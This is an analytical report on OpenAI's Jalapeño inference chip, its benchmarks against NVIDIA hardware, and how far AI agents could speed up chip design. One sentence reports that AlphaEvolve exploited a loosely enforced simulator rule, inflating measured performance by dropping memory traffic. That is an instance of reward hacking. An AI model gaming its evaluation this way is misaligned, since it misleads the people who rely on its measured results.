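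Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware team, explained at an industry forum how those hours accumulate. Futurum Group quotes him as saying that his engineers start hundreds of agents to run verification, timing closure and area optimisation overnight. Other models analyse the logs to identify problems and adjust the settings of the design tools. Much of this is conventional chip-design software, run far more often than a human team could manage.

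AI contributed more visibly to the kernels. OpenAI's engineers used its coding agent, Codex, to get three open-weight models running well on Jalapeño within two months, although the original production plan included none of them. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' versions. OpenAI notes that these figures do not apply to the full model. If the selected parts took up half of the running time, the whole model would run only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

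Some of the kernels are around 3,000 lines long. Shan and colleagues report that people worked closely with the agents on the early kernels. Later, an internal version of Codex wrote efficient kernels for DeepSeek's unusual form of attention without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. As the software improved, throughput at some operating points more than doubled in under two weeks.

The expectation that AI would program the chip may also have influenced its design. Jalapeño's cores fetch data before they need it, and a kernel runs well only if the right data arrives in time. Programmers find that harder to predict than the explicit transfers on most accelerators. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* explains that OpenAI uses Codex to search for a good fetching pattern for each size of matrix. A company that relied on human programmers might have rejected such a design as too much work to program.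 If so, AI's influence on the chip goes beyond the 8 and 10 percent, but nobody has measured it.

### The August benchmarks

OpenAI published its first full results for Jalapeño on August 25, 2026. It used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, to compare the chip with NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and a reply of about 1,000. The table gives Jalapeño's result first and NVIDIA's second. Throughput includes both prompt and reply tokens.

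| Model and NVIDIA system | Peak throughput (tokens per second per kilowatt) | Shortest time for a complete request | Highest speed for one user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 694 / 182 |

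Jalapeño's peak throughput per kilowatt was 1.5 to 1.9 times NVIDIA's, and its latency was lower by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6. For GPT-OSS, the throughput ratio is 85,448 ÷ 44,960, or 1.9. The throughput figures use each chip's rated power (the maximum its manufacturer specifies), which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

Multiplying by those ratings gives the throughput of a single accelerator. One Jalapeño processes about 59,800 tokens per second (85,448 × 0.7) and one GB200 about 54,000 (44,960 × 1.2). Jalapeño does only 11 percent more work per chip, so most of its advantage comes from its lower power rating. On the two larger models, it does less work per chip than the GB300, by 17 percent on DeepSeek R1 and 23 percent on Kimi K2.5. A GB300 has two large compute dies and Jalapeño has one, so the per-chip comparison overstates Jalapeño's weakness. Shan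 and colleagues also explain that OpenAI is short of data-centre power, not of money or floor space, so work per watt matters most to it.

Rated power is easy to look up, but it isn't what a chip actually draws. In these tests Jalapeño stayed at or below 550 watts. OpenAI gave no such measurement for the NVIDIA chips, so the true ratio in energy per token could be higher or lower than 1.9. The ratings also leave out processors, switches and other equipment. According to Shan and colleagues' figures, a complete system of 128 Jalapeños needs roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per accelerator. When they counted all the electricity a site draws from the grid, Jalapeño still beat Blackwell at almost every operating point.

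### Where the ratios above 50 come from

OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño delivers 53.7 times the throughput per kilowatt of the GB200 on GPT-OSS. Compared with the GB300, it reports 104.3 times the throughput per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1 and 56.1 times on Kimi K2.5. These ratios apply only at the highest speed per user that each NVIDIA system can reach.

Serving systems normally handle many users as a batch. The chips read the model's weights from memory once and use them to compute the next token for everyone in the batch. A bigger batch shares that read among more users, but each of them waits longer for the next token. The GB200 system reaches its top speed of 535 tokens per second on GPT-OSS only when it serves one user at a time. All of its power then goes to a single conversation, and its throughput falls to 427 tokens per second per kilowatt, about a hundredth of its peak.

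Jalapeño can reach 1,459 tokens per second for a single user, so at 535 it still has room for a large batch and delivers 22,935 tokens per second per kilowatt, 53.7 times the GB200's 427. At 600 tokens per second the ratio would be infinite, because the GB200 cannot run that fast in this test. Gains this large matter to someone who needs very quick replies, perhaps for an agent that takes hundreds of steps in sequence, while a data centre full of ordinary requests would see a ratio closer to 1.5 to 1.9.

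OpenAI supplied all of these numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models scored as well on a set of mathematics problems on Jalapeño as on NVIDIA chips, which makes serious error unlikely. Their main reservation is that the runs used single requests of fixed length, which are much easier to tune for than the long, many-turn sessions of real agents. They had seen no Jalapeño results on AgentX, their benchmark for such sessions, although NVIDIA and AMD had already published AgentX results for larger and newer models.

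### Against NVIDIA's Rubin

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair", because Jalapeño's real competitor is Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation. Rubin reached tape-out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño. Both chips are made on the same TSMC process and use HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, while Blackwell is made on an older process and uses older memory.

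Jalapeño still produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in the results that NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July. Only Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The two chips produced about the same number of tokens per dollar of total cost. Shan and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding typically makes tokens three to five times cheaper, so Jalapeño could take the lead on cost once OpenAI adds it. But the Rubin results came from early samples, and NVIDIA's software will improve too. Part of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from Broadcom's profit margins, which are lower than NVIDIA's.

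Jalapeño and Rubin are close in raw arithmetic per watt. A revised Jalapeño that was being manufactured in August can perform 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations per second at 700 watts, compared with 17.5 quadrillion for one of Rubin's compute dies at 900 to 1,150 watts. That is about 19 trillion per watt for Jalapeño and 15 to 19 trillion for Rubin. Any advantage in tokens per watt must therefore come mostly from keeping the arithmetic units busy.

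### How much of the gain is due to AI

Memory probably explains much of the lead over Blackwell. Jalapeño reads 15.4 terabytes per second from its HBM4. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* gives 576 terabytes per second for a GB300 system with 72 accelerators, or 8 per accelerator. Jalapeño has nearly four times the bandwidth of a GB300 accelerator per rated watt, and bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate a reply. OpenAI bought the faster memory, as NVIDIA did for Rubin.

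Specialisation accounts for another large part. Jalapeño does not have to train models, so OpenAI could accept a lower arithmetic rate and a lower power limit. Its designers divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own nearby section of memory, so that weights and cached values seldom travel far. Tom's Hardware finds the chip's specifications barely impressive beside those of Blackwell Ultra, the generation of the GB300, which has roughly three times its peak rate at 8-bit precision. The slices are a large part of why Jalapeño performs so much better than its specifications suggest, and neither OpenAI nor any outside analyst credits AI with inventing them.

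The team's experience matters as well. Ho worked on several generations of Google's TPU and on Anton, a line of supercomputers for molecular simulation, and he co-founded a company that made chip-verification tools, according to Optica's *Richard Ho*. Broadcom had years of experience with TPUs and other custom accelerators, and Brockman said that OpenAI could not have started from nothing without Broadcom. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on accelerators for longer with less success. Money and a large AI business are evidently not enough to succeed.

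AI's measured effect on the hardware is small, since savings of 8 and 10 percent in some of the blocks can account for only a small part of a 50 to 90 percent advantage in throughput per watt. Its effect on the software is larger, because Codex helped write the kernels behind all three benchmark results. But AI can write kernels for NVIDIA's chips too. If it also made those 1.5 times as fast, Jalapeño would lose part of its lead, although everyone's AI would become cheaper to run. OpenAI credits the nine months jointly to its models, Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers, so AI could have shortened the schedule by anything from a few weeks to several months.

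A controlled experiment could separate these causes. Two teams of similar skill would receive the same specification, factory process, design tools and deadline, but only one would have AI agents. The difference in area, power, bugs and engineer hours would be AI's contribution. No company will pay to design a whole accelerator twice, but a company could run the experiment on single blocks at modest cost. OpenAI's own before-and-after figures don't isolate AI's contribution, because its engineers would also have improved the first versions given more time. A test of the software would run human-written and AI-written kernels on both Jalapeño and Rubin, with equal effort on each.

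Futurum Group suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip reaches tape-out faster than the first. A much longer schedule would suggest that the nine months were a one-off, but a shorter one would be weak evidence that AI sped up the design, since the team now has experience, working software and an earlier design to build on.

### Deployment

In June, Axios reported that Broadcom expected Microsoft and other partners to be running the first chips commercially before 2027. By August, OpenAI was planning a limited number of systems in 2026 and more capacity in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). As of early December, no one had publicly reported that deployment had begun. Shan and colleagues expected reliability tests in data centres to continue through January and production to rise gradually over 2027, with most of the output towards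 the end of the year.

OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, which would be about 80,000 chips at 160 kilowatts per 128 chips. Its goal for 2029 is 10 gigawatts across all its custom chips, a hundred times as much. The second generation is deep in development. Jalapeño exists only as engineering samples, so the AI that helps design its successor still runs almost entirely on other companies' accelerators.

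## How far faster AI researchers could shorten a chip project

AI could do much of the work on a new accelerator many times faster than people, but the whole project would speed up by much less because part of any schedule is spent waiting for simulators, test chips and laboratory measurements. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, an 18-month project would probably still take five to nine months.

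### More workers, faster workers and better ideas

A chip company that uses AI labour can gain more workers, faster workers or workers with better ideas. Extra workers help most when a job splits into independent parts, such as testing a hundred separate blocks. Each addition to a large team helps less than the one before, because people duplicate work and wait for each other. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary AI companies of different sizes. They in effect assume that a company with 50 times as many researchers (200,000 instead of 4,000) gets only about 3.2 times as much done (50^0.3).

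Faster workers also shorten jobs that can't be split among several workers, such as debugging, where each step depends on the result of the last. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, partly because they never stop for the night. Their best guess is that 200,000 of these researchers, all as good as the best humans, would make the company's software progress about 20 times as fast. If nothing else held the company back, progress would be 160 times as fast (50 from speed × 3.2 from numbers).

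Better ideas can improve a chip without making it ready any sooner. In November 2025, a system called ArchAgent used AlphaEvolve to find new rules for choosing which data a processor should discard from its fast memory. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that these rules beat the best human-designed ones under competition conditions. In an early experiment, AlphaEvolve had exploited a badly enforced rule in the simulator, raising measured performance by dropping memory traffic.

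Accelerators with higher throughput let a company run more AI engineers, and lower latency makes each engineer faster. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that one AI researcher working at 50 times human speed would occupy about ten H100s (NVIDIA GPUs from 2022). The same ten chips could instead run at least 50 researchers at human speed.

The gain from lower latency depends on how much of its time an agent spends writing. Jalapeño's top speed for one user on GPT-OSS was 2.7 times the GB200's, so an agent that did nothing but write would finish in 37 percent of the time. But in AIChipBench, one pass of tests and synthesis took 162 minutes for a mid-sized decoder. If an agent wrote for an hour between passes, the faster chip would shorten each cycle by 17 percent, from 222 minutes to 184.

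### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation does nothing for the time the rest takes. The same arithmetic applies to a project. If AI can speed up a share p of the project's time by a factor of s, then:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In an 18-month project with p = 0.7, AI can speed up 12.6 months of the work but not the other 5.4. With s = 10, the 12.6 months shrink to about 1.3, so the project takes 6.7 months, a speed-up of 2.7 times. Even if s grew without limit, the project would still take 5.4 months, a speed-up of 3.3 times.

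| Share of time AI can speed up (p) | Length with s = 10 | Length with s without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 9.0 months |
| 0.7 | 6.7 months | 5.4 months |
| 0.9 | 3.4 months | 1.8 months |

Once AI works ten times as fast as people, further speedups shorten the project only a little. If p, the share of the project that AI speeds up, is 0.7, going from ten times to infinitely fast saves 1.3 months, whereas raising p to 0.9 saves more than three months. *Design Conductor* (2026), about the first version of Verkor's system, concludes that agents have to cover the whole design process to avoid the limit set by Amdahl's law.

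Estimates of p vary because many of them measure the share of effort, while Amdahl's law uses the share of the schedule. A hundred engineers working in parallel for a month put in a hundred months of effort but use up one month of the schedule. *AgentDV* (2026) puts verification at 50 to 60 percent of a custom chip project, and Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, put it at up to 70 percent of the effort. ChipAgents, which sells design agents, estimates that verification and RTL design together take 85 percent of engineering time. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, cites interviews with experts who put RTL and verification at 12 to 14 months of a roughly two-year project, which gives a p of 0.5 to 0.58 for those two stages.

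Synopsys, one of the three large suppliers of chip-design software, reports reaching verified RTL up to 50 times as fast in one demonstration. If RTL and verification took 13 months of a 24-month project, a 50-fold speed-up would cut the total to 11.3 months, and a tenfold one to 12.3. Huxiu reports that AI is cutting design cycles of 18 to 24 months to under a year. For a two-year project, that would require large savings in other stages too, or counting from a later starting point, as with Jalapeño's nine months.

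Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, considers a hypothetical chip project that ends with tests of the finished chip. Design and verification take half the time, physical checks 20 percent, manufacture 20 percent and the final tests 10 percent. In the middle scenario, AI makes design four times as fast and verification twice as fast, with smaller gains elsewhere, and the whole project runs 1.47 times as fast. In the most optimistic scenario, it runs 2.0 times as fast. Wang chose all these inputs for illustration, and a factor of two for verification looks low compared with what agents did in 2026. But with the same shares of time, even instant design and verification would only double the project's speed if nothing else changed.

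### What AI engineers would still wait for

Simulation and synthesis fill part of the remaining time. Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the agents Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens now sell all depend on older design tools. According to Wong and colleagues, a full round of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of processor-core hours. Cui and colleagues had agents add three sets of instructions to an open-source processor, and the language model cost between $5 and $46 per set. Tests used most of the computing, and comparing the new processor with a reference simulator took 50 to 66 percent of all machine use.

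Quick feedback can also be misleading. According to Huxiu, a circuit that looks better after synthesis is often no better after placement and routing, and it can take days to find out. Even an agent that thinks in seconds has to wait for that result or risk building on a mistake.

Test chips take longer. Wong and colleagues report that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production and that each new version adds months. When chips arrive from the fab, engineers mount them on special boards, look for faults, and stress some with heat and voltage to see how long they last. AI can choose the next measurement and analyse the results, but a reliability test has to run long enough for weak parts to fail.

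People also have to approve the design. An industry expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI's Potential And Limitations In Chip Design* expects the repetitive work of running design tools to be highly automated within about two years, but wants a person to keep checking for mistakes. Chip companies also test new agents cautiously. Huxiu describes a typical trial in which fewer than ten engineers use an agent for a year to 18 months before the company decides whether to expand its use. That delay comes from lack of trust, so it should shrink as agents build a track record.

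### Chip design and process research

Chip design is mostly digital, but research on manufacturing processes and lithography depends on physical experiments. TSMC's engineers look for combinations of materials, temperatures and etching times that produce working transistors, and ASML's engineers have to build and measure machines. If physical experiments took 70 percent of such a project, infinitely fast thinking would speed it up by a factor of only 1.4.

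Only a few firms also have detailed process knowledge, and an experiment by Cui and colleagues shows how this limits AI even in chip design. An agent tried to raise a processor's clock rate, using timing reports for an old 130-nanometre process whose details are public. In under five days of running, and with $202 of model use, it raised the clock rate from about 47 to 95 megahertz. The researchers also tested each version on a commercial 16-nanometre process without telling the agent. On that process, the agent's first change improved the slowest signal path by about 70 percent, and none of the later changes helped. The researchers could not give the agent the 16-nanometre results because the fab's data is secret and the model belonged to another company. An AI developer that wanted to automate process research would need far more of that data, and probably a partnership with a fab.

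Some of the computing used in chip manufacturing has already become much faster. Light blurs the pattern on a mask when printing it onto a wafer, so engineers compute a distorted mask that will print correctly. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) reports that cuLitho, NVIDIA's software for this job, runs up to 57 times as fast on GPUs as the production software it replaces. The paper also describes how each improvement exposes a new bottleneck in the calculation. Better accelerators directly help engineers make chips in this way, but they don't make the printing machines run faster. Wang cites an industry analysis in which AI raised the throughput of factory equipment by 3 to 5 percent in selected uses.

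### How large the first speed-up could be

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) estimates that progress in AI software would become 2 to 20 times faster when AI first takes over from people, before any later feedback. It points out that each leading AI company had only a few hundred people on software research, and that millions of AI workers could soon outnumber them.

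Forethought bases its chip estimates on interviews with experts about design. The experts thought that an AI designer with narrow skills and 100 times human speed might raise FLOP per dollar by a factor of 1.5 to 4 within a year, which Forethought converts into hardware progress two to four times as fast as before. A "perfect" GPU design might raise FLOP per dollar by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. If that took two years, Forethought estimates that progress would be 4 to 14 times as fast as before.

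The figure of 14 looks too high. If these gains come on top of the recent trend, in which compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, the narrow designer makes compute per dollar double 2 to 4.4 times as fast, close to Forethought's range. A tenfold gain over two years gives 3.8, also close, but a hundredfold gain gives only 6.7. A company can also make the gain from a perfect design only once.

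On headcount alone, chip design would probably gain less from AI workers than software would, because many more people already work on it. Huxiu puts the labour cost of chip design at over $80 billion a year, which would pay for about 400,000 engineers at $200,000 each. Chan and colleagues' 20 million potential AI workers would multiply that workforce by about 50, but would multiply a 500-person software team by 40,000. If output grew with the 0.3 power of the workforce, as in Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison, chip design would become about three times as productive and AI software development about 24 times.

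This comparison exaggerates the difference, since most of those engineers design chips for phones, cars and other products. If 20,000 people worked on AI accelerators, the same formula would give a factor of eight. AI companies have also grown since early 2025, and with 4,000 software researchers their factor would fall to 13. Chip companies are also short of engineers, because each generation of chips takes more work to design. Wong and colleagues report that chip complexity grows by about 50 percent a year and design productivity by about 20 percent.

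An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person also keeps that advantage whether it replaces ten people or 10,000. So a larger existing workforce is a reason to expect a smaller first speed-up for chips, but probably not the main one. Time spent on physical work matters more, because it limits the benefit of AI workers however many there are and however fast they think.

### Whether AI can shorten the waiting too

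Amdahl's law treats p as fixed, but AI could also change how much of a project consists of waiting. For example, a neural network trained on earlier simulation results could replace slow simulations by predicting their results. Wang warns that a predictor can be accurate on average and still fail near the limits of power or timing, where designers most need it. The 16-nanometre result also shows that feedback from one process can carry over badly to another. Learned predictors are therefore safest as a filter that rejects poor designs before the exact tools check the rest.

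Exact simulation is getting faster too. ChampSim, a software simulator, needed days to run a billion instructions of one workload on a four-core processor. Cui and colleagues put their processor on FPGAs and ran over 25 trillion instructions to check the agents' changes. Using GPUs to simulate transistor physics can reduce the number of costly prototypes, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TCAD For GPUs And GPUs For TCAD*.

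Companies can also buy more capacity. If agents submit 30 designs a day and each needs eight hours on a server, ten servers can just keep up. At 60 designs a day, the queue keeps growing until the company adds servers or filters out weak designs. Too few software licences can cause the same backlog. In September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys announced a model that will learn to operate Synopsys's tools directly, and Huxiu reports that they plan to sell it together with computing power and licences.

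Fewer failed prototypes could save more time than faster engineers. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. If each failure adds six months for repairs, new masks and another three or four months in the fab, the average project loses 5.2 months, and halving the failure rate would save 2.6. That is twice the time saved on the 18-month project when AI went from ten times human speed to infinitely fast. Agents could plausibly halve the failure rate by verifying designs more thoroughly, but very few chips designed largely by agents have come back from a fab, so their failure rate is unknown.

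Negele, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, finds that design firms could probably also shorten the time from tape-out to mass production by spending more than now makes commercial sense. A company that expected each new chip to speed up its AI research might pay the extra money.

Finally, a company with plenty of AI engineers can run projects in parallel. It could develop several designs at once and manufacture only the best, which improves the chip without delaying it. It could also start a new 12-month project every three months and so release four chips a year. But each project would begin before the previous three had finished, so its engineers would have to choose the architecture without measurements from those chips. Anything learned from a finished chip would still take a year to reach a new one.

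## What new accelerators deliver per watt and per dollar

Designing chips faster helps AI only if each new chip is clearly better than the last. From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on accelerators bought about 49 percent more computing performance each year. One generation can improve on the previous one by much more than that when running language models, partly because memory has lately improved faster than arithmetic. AI-assisted design has not visibly changed the trend so far.

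### Transistors, packages and precision

A chip's peak speed can rise a lot with little improvement in its circuits. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. The B200 followed about two years later, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists its peak as 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, 9.1 times as many. Numbers a quarter as long account for a factor of four, and a package with two large dies instead of one accounts for a factor of two. Everything else accounts for a factor of only 1.14.

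Transistor improvements contributed little here because TSMC made both chips on versions of the same process. A new process helps more. TSMC says its 3-nanometre process, used for NVIDIA's Rubin, needs about a third less power than its 5-nanometre process at the same speed. Manufacturers have made similar gains for decades, though each step now takes more time and money.

A second die doubles the work one package can do, but it also roughly doubles the power and the cost of the silicon. Companies can keep adding dies, and neighbouring dies exchange data more efficiently than separate packages do, but work per watt improves only a little. The H100 is rated at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000 watts, so the ninefold gain in operations is only a 6.4-fold gain per watt. Without the change in precision, the gain per watt would be 1.6-fold.

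Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits only 16. Neural networks tolerate coarse rounding because each result is a sum of many products, and the errors partly cancel. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers, so the H100's peak speed doubles from 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers to 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit weights also take half the memory and half the time to read. Halving the number of bits can therefore double a chip's throughput whether arithmetic or memory is the limit.

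NVIDIA added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100's generation and 4-bit with the B200's. Only two more halvings are possible, to two bits and then to one, and they are much harder. Rubin's newest format has not reached two bits. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) explains that Rubin can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, which 512 weights share. Each weight takes 3.125 bits with the tables included. For Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, this cuts storage from about 1,490 gigabytes in an ordinary 4-bit format to 1,090.

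Reading those weights takes 27 percent less time, whereas halving their size would save 50 percent. The new format doesn't speed up arithmetic, because Rubin converts each index back into an 8-bit number before multiplying. It may also lose some accuracy. NVIDIA's own 4-bit format adjusts its scale for every 16 weights, so it can capture local differences that a table shared by 512 weights averages out.

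Each gain from specialisation also comes only once, because a company can't remove the same feature twice. For the B300, NVIDIA removed nearly all of the B200's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but language models don't, and raised the 4-bit speed by half. A company can still specialise again when the work changes, for example by adding circuits for a new form of attention.

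### Why peak FLOP per second misleads

A chip reaches its peak speed only if memory supplies data fast enough. A model with 70 billion eight-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes, and an H100 has to read all of it from memory to produce one token for one user. The chip reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens per second. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so producing 48 tokens per second requires 6.7 trillion operations per second. That is about 0.3 percent of the chip's 8-bit peak, and the arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time.

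Serving users in batches makes better use of the chip's arithmetic capacity, which in this example would become the limit at about 300 users. But the model leaves only 10 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory for the users' key–value caches, which could fill that space long before the batch reached 300.

Comparing NVIDIA's H200 with the H100 nearly isolates the effect of memory on performance. The two chips use the same die and have the same peak compute, but the H200 has more memory (141 gigabytes) and reads it faster (4.8 terabytes per second). According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Memory bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, so bigger batches probably explain the rest of the gain. With 8-bit weights, the H200 has seven times as much memory left for the caches those batches need.

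Memory capacity can matter even more in a full rack. The GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as the GB200, has the same memory bandwidth and costs 1.2 times as much to run. From those figures, it should do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar, but SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured up to 2.31 times as much on a model with 1.6 trillion weights. The GB300's additional memory let engineers spread the model across the rack in a more efficient arrangement that would not fit on the GB200. Such gains come in jumps, when a better arrangement first fits in memory, and depend on the size of the model.

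Large models also need fast links, because accelerators that share a model have to exchange partial results for every token. An H100 server connects eight GPUs at 450 gigabytes per second each, about a seventh of the speed of each chip's memory. Blackwell racks connect 72 GPUs. Designers can make links faster in each generation, but the jump from 8 to 72 GPUs will be hard to repeat with copper cables, which carry fast signals only over short distances.

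Higher memory bandwidth is currently the most productive gain that companies can repeat. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts the increase at two to three times per generation. But memory latency, the delay before the first data arrives, has not improved. Latency matters most when one user wants the fastest possible reply, because the chip then has few other requests to work on while it waits. Faster memory is also more expensive and in short supply.

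### Epoch AI's measurements

The figure of 49 percent a year comes from the research institute Epoch AI. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total rated performance of the accelerators sold by what buyers had paid, in constant dollars, so chips that sold more count for more. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year, near the bottom of that range.

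Epoch multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that switching to lower precision doesn't count as an improvement in itself. The H100, for example, scores almost the same with 16-bit numbers (989 × 16 = 15,824) as with 8-bit numbers (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Growth in plain FLOP per second per dollar would have been faster.

Most of the growth in performance per dollar came after mid-2024, when it began to roughly double each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Before then, it grew by only 6 percent a year. Export rules also affected the average. In late 2024, about a tenth of spending went to the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA made for China. The H20 had a third of the H100's performance per dollar. A year later, Epoch recorded no H20 sales, a change that would have raised the average by about 9 percent even without progress in chip design.

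According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, spending must have grown about 1.7-fold (1.49 × 1.7 = 2.5). On a logarithmic scale, better performance per dollar accounts for a little over two-fifths of the growth in new compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

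Peak FLOP measures only arithmetic, but Epoch's newer Inference Performance Index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li (2026) introduced the index in November in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. It expresses each accelerator's inference performance in GB300 equivalents (Nexithon Technologies, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix*, 2026), so a chip with a score of 0.5 would do half as much inference as a GB300.

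Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The world's accelerators could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of 8-bit compute as a year earlier. Growth in memory bandwidth is a likely reason. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites another Epoch estimate, that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year.

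An index is still a compromise, because its score depends on the models, prompt lengths and reply speeds chosen for it. Nexithon Technologies cites a November benchmark in which NVIDIA's newest system produced 48,929 tokens per second while handling 1,536 requests at once, or only about 32 per user. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to 804.

### Vera Rubin, from 2 to 30 times better

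That system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs that succeeds the GB300. Published comparisons of the two differ by a factor of 15. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) covers the September round of an established industry benchmark. Ibarra and colleagues analysed the early results that CoreWeave published in July. NVIDIA (2026) reported provisional results from MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark in which agents do coding and office work. Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026) presents NVIDIA's own tests with recorded coding sessions.

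| Comparison | Rubin's advantage over the GB300 |
|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference | 1.95 times the speed |
| CoreWeave, up to 100 tokens per second per user | about 2 times the output per megawatt |
| CoreWeave, 200 tokens per second per user | about 4 times |
| CoreWeave, 300 tokens per second per user | 5.4 times |
| MLPerf Endpoints, at least 50 tokens per second per user | 11 times the output per kilowatt |
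| NVIDIA's tests with coding sessions | up to 30 times the output per megawatt |

The lowest ratios are consistent with the hardware specifications. Rubin does 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as Blackwell and reads memory 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra. At modest reply speeds, large batches keep the arithmetic units busy, and Rubin's advantage is about twofold. At higher speeds, the batches shrink and memory speed matters more. The 5.4 ratio is high because it was measured at a speed the GB300 can barely reach, which also explains Jalapeño's ratios above 50.

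The MLPerf Endpoints result has a similar explanation. With Kimi K3, 32 Rubin GPUs served 1,024 requests at once and produced 41,414 tokens per second from 101 kilowatts. The GB300 system used 48 GPUs to serve only 48 requests at once and produced 2,210 tokens per second from 60 kilowatts. At that load, each user received 56 tokens per second, close to the minimum of 50, so the system had little room for more requests. Rubin produced 28 times as many tokens per second per GPU, but each Rubin GPU needed 2.5 times as much power, so it produced 11 times as many per kilowatt.

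Long agent sessions, which need a lot of fast memory, favour Rubin. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the benchmark that NVIDIA's recordings come from, which has contexts of up to a million tokens and in which over 95 percent of the cached values can be reused. But the ratio of 30 is the highest NVIDIA found in any of its tests, and IT Brief New Zealand notes that the company described the results as early.

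For a data centre with mixed work, a two- to fourfold gain per watt seems the most reasonable estimate, with a larger gain for demanding agents. The gain per dollar is smaller because Rubin costs more. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, compared with $2.36 for a GB300. Better software should improve Rubin's early results, but the GB300 keeps improving too. In the September MLPerf round, software alone made NVIDIA's systems up to 1.6 times as fast as in the previous round.

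### Google, AMD and Amazon

NVIDIA's competitors now publish enough results for some direct comparisons. The table's middle column gives Epoch's rated performance per dollar for chips sold in late 2025, with the H100 set to 1. Only the first results column contains measurements.

| Maker | Measured on working chips | Shipped: rated performance per dollar | Announced successors |
|---|---|---|---|
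| NVIDIA | Vera Rubin: 1.95 times the GB300's speed | GB300: 2.3 | Rubin Ultra, Feynman |
| Google | Ironwood (TPU v7): up to 1.5 times the B200's and B300's performance per dollar | TPU v6e: 5.9 | TPU 8t, TPU 8i |
| AMD | MI455X: 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek R1 | MI350X: no separate figure | MI500 series |
| Amazon | Trainium3: up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar | Trainium2: 4.4 | Trainium4 |

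The Ironwood result comes from *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), which tested single requests at 8-bit precision. That precision favors Google, since Blackwell is faster with 4-bit numbers. Google is also moving quickly to more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total compute, so the average chip was about 20 percent more powerful.

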